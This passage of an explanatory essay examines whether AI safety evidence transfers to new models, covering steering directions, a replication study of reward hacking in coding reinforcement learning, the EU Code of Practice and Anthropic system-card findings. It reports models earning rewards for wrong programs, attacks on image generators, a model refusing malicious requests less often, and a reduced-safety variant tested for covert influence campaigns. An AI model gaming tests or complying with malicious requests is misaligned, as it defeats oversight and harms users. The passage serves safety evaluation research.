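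It is less certain what the direction represents. The researchers fitted a second direction to whether a model called any tool, harmful or not. In the smaller models, this tool-use direction was nearly identical to the direction for unsafe calls (cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). In the larger Ministral model, the tool-use direction reduced unsafe calls by 10.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the translated safety direction. In the larger Llama model, it reduced them by 28.4 points. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the model less likely to use tools when it receives a harmful request. The translated safety direction hardly changed accuracy on harmless tasks, which is evidence against a general drop in tool use. But a team that assumed the direction represents harm would be relying on a mechanism that the experiment doesn't establish.

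The measured benefit also depends on which AI judge labels the calls. In the larger Llama model, one judge's labels gave a reduction of 12.4 points and another's gave 38.6. The two judges disagreed on 59% of the candidate unsafe calls in that model.

The researchers also did not predict the effects in models they had not tested. They used the larger model's own responses to choose the strength of each shift and the layer to apply it to. For Ministral, they chose a strength of −0.25 in the smaller model and −1 in the larger one. With this method, a developer does not have to learn a new direction from examples of harmful behavior, but still needs access to the new model's activations and a round of tests.

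*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* extends the idea to image generators. A direction learned in Llama-3.1-8B reduced the success rate of attacks on Flux1-Dev from 28.6% to 3.5%, and on Qwen-Image from 38.4% to 8.7%. These results support the view that models with different designs can represent safety in related ways. Here too, the researchers had to fit a new map for each generator, so they could not have applied the direction to a generator that did not yet exist.

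### Predicting before testing

Researchers can learn more from a new model if they commit to a prediction first. Zhang (2026) did this across model families in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which studied reinforcement learning for programming, where a model earns a reward when its program passes a set of tests. Weak tests pass some wrong programs, so training can reward mistakes.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same tasks under two conditions, one with the original tests (about three per task) and one with many more (about 105 per task). Before collecting data from two other model families, Zhang chose deepseek-coder-1.3b as the model whose results would determine whether the findings had replicated, and Llama-3.2-1B as an additional check. Zhang also set criteria for success in advance, such as whether a low-effort inspection before training would identify the tasks on which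 wrong programs earn rewards.

The deciding family met all three criteria. In the first experiment, stricter tests had improved performance on new tasks by only 0.2 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. The upper bound stayed within the 1.5-point margin set in advance in all three families.

The replication also showed which claims were too specific. About 48% of the wrongly rewarded programs in the Qwen model contained real errors, rather than failing the larger set of tests for some other reason, compared with 45% and 63% in the other two families. Zhang concluded that the finding of a "large" share had replicated, but the exact figure had not. Another pattern, which Zhang had found by exploring the Qwen data, did not replicate cleanly. One family tended in the opposite direction, and the other agreed but had too little data to be convincing. Without a plan fixed in advance, a reader might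 have struggled to tell this pattern from the stronger findings.

All three models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so the experiment tested predictions about other developers' models but not about more capable ones. Zhang makes no claim beyond that scale, but the design would work just as well for a future model. Before the model's release, a team could publish the exact intervention, the test, the predicted effect and the result that would count as failure.

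The prediction should be narrow enough that a plausible result could contradict it. The interval for a fifth model in version B, −3 to 24 points, would contain almost any likely outcome, so a result inside it would hardly strengthen the case. Suppose instead that the team has measured how often the new model recognizes harmful requests, and its theory predicts an effect of 16.5 points. An observed effect of 6 points with a standard error of 1 would then be strong evidence against the theory. An effect of 16 would support the theory much more than it would support the wide interval.

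### What regulators and developers accept

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model for a particular risk, under certain conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks for that risk, apart from a negligible margin of error. The new model must also have no known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

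If the new model qualifies, the developer can skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires for that risk. The developer still has to run the benchmarks on the new model, so the earlier evidence replaces only part of the testing. The conditions are sensible because they cover relevant differences as well as scores. The benchmark comparison is their weak point and should be a non-inferiority test, because a small benchmark can miss a real increase.

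Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar argument, based on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had already assessed as very low, and having no new concerning alignment properties. Lower capability is not enough on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models, even though the model is less capable than the company's best.

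Past experience is only one argument for claims about more capable models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons to doubt that its models have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way the company trained the current models, and tests of those models. The report also lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

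Developers do retest many behaviors on each release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company deployed the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but also reran its safety evaluations. Compared with Opus 5, the new model did better in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic would have missed these changes if it had relied on results from Opus 5.

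The safeguards can change as well. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic considered its safeguards equally robust. The drop could reflect fewer false alarms or more missed misuse, so it can't confirm that robustness stayed the same. The tests change too. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says it added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests. After such a change, a developer has to run the older models on the new tests to compare versions fairly.

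A chain of comparisons can also hide a gradual decline. If the test allows each release to be up to 1 point less safe than the one before, ten releases can lose 10 points in total without any of them failing. On the related issue of biological risk, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the latest improvement probably didn't cross Anthropic's higher threshold, but doubts that the method will catch a step change in advance. Comparing every release with the same fixed reference model keeps small losses from accumulating unnoticed, but doesn't solve the problem of sudden changes.

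Measuring whether an intervention carried over to a new model requires testing that model with and without it. Retesting only the finished model doesn't isolate the intervention's effect. A developer can switch off a system prompt or a filter for the comparison, but testing safety training requires a separate version of the model without that training. Anthropic tested a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to measure its ability to run a covert influence campaign. Running such a variant of each new release through the ordinary safety tests as well would give an estimate of what the training does in that release.
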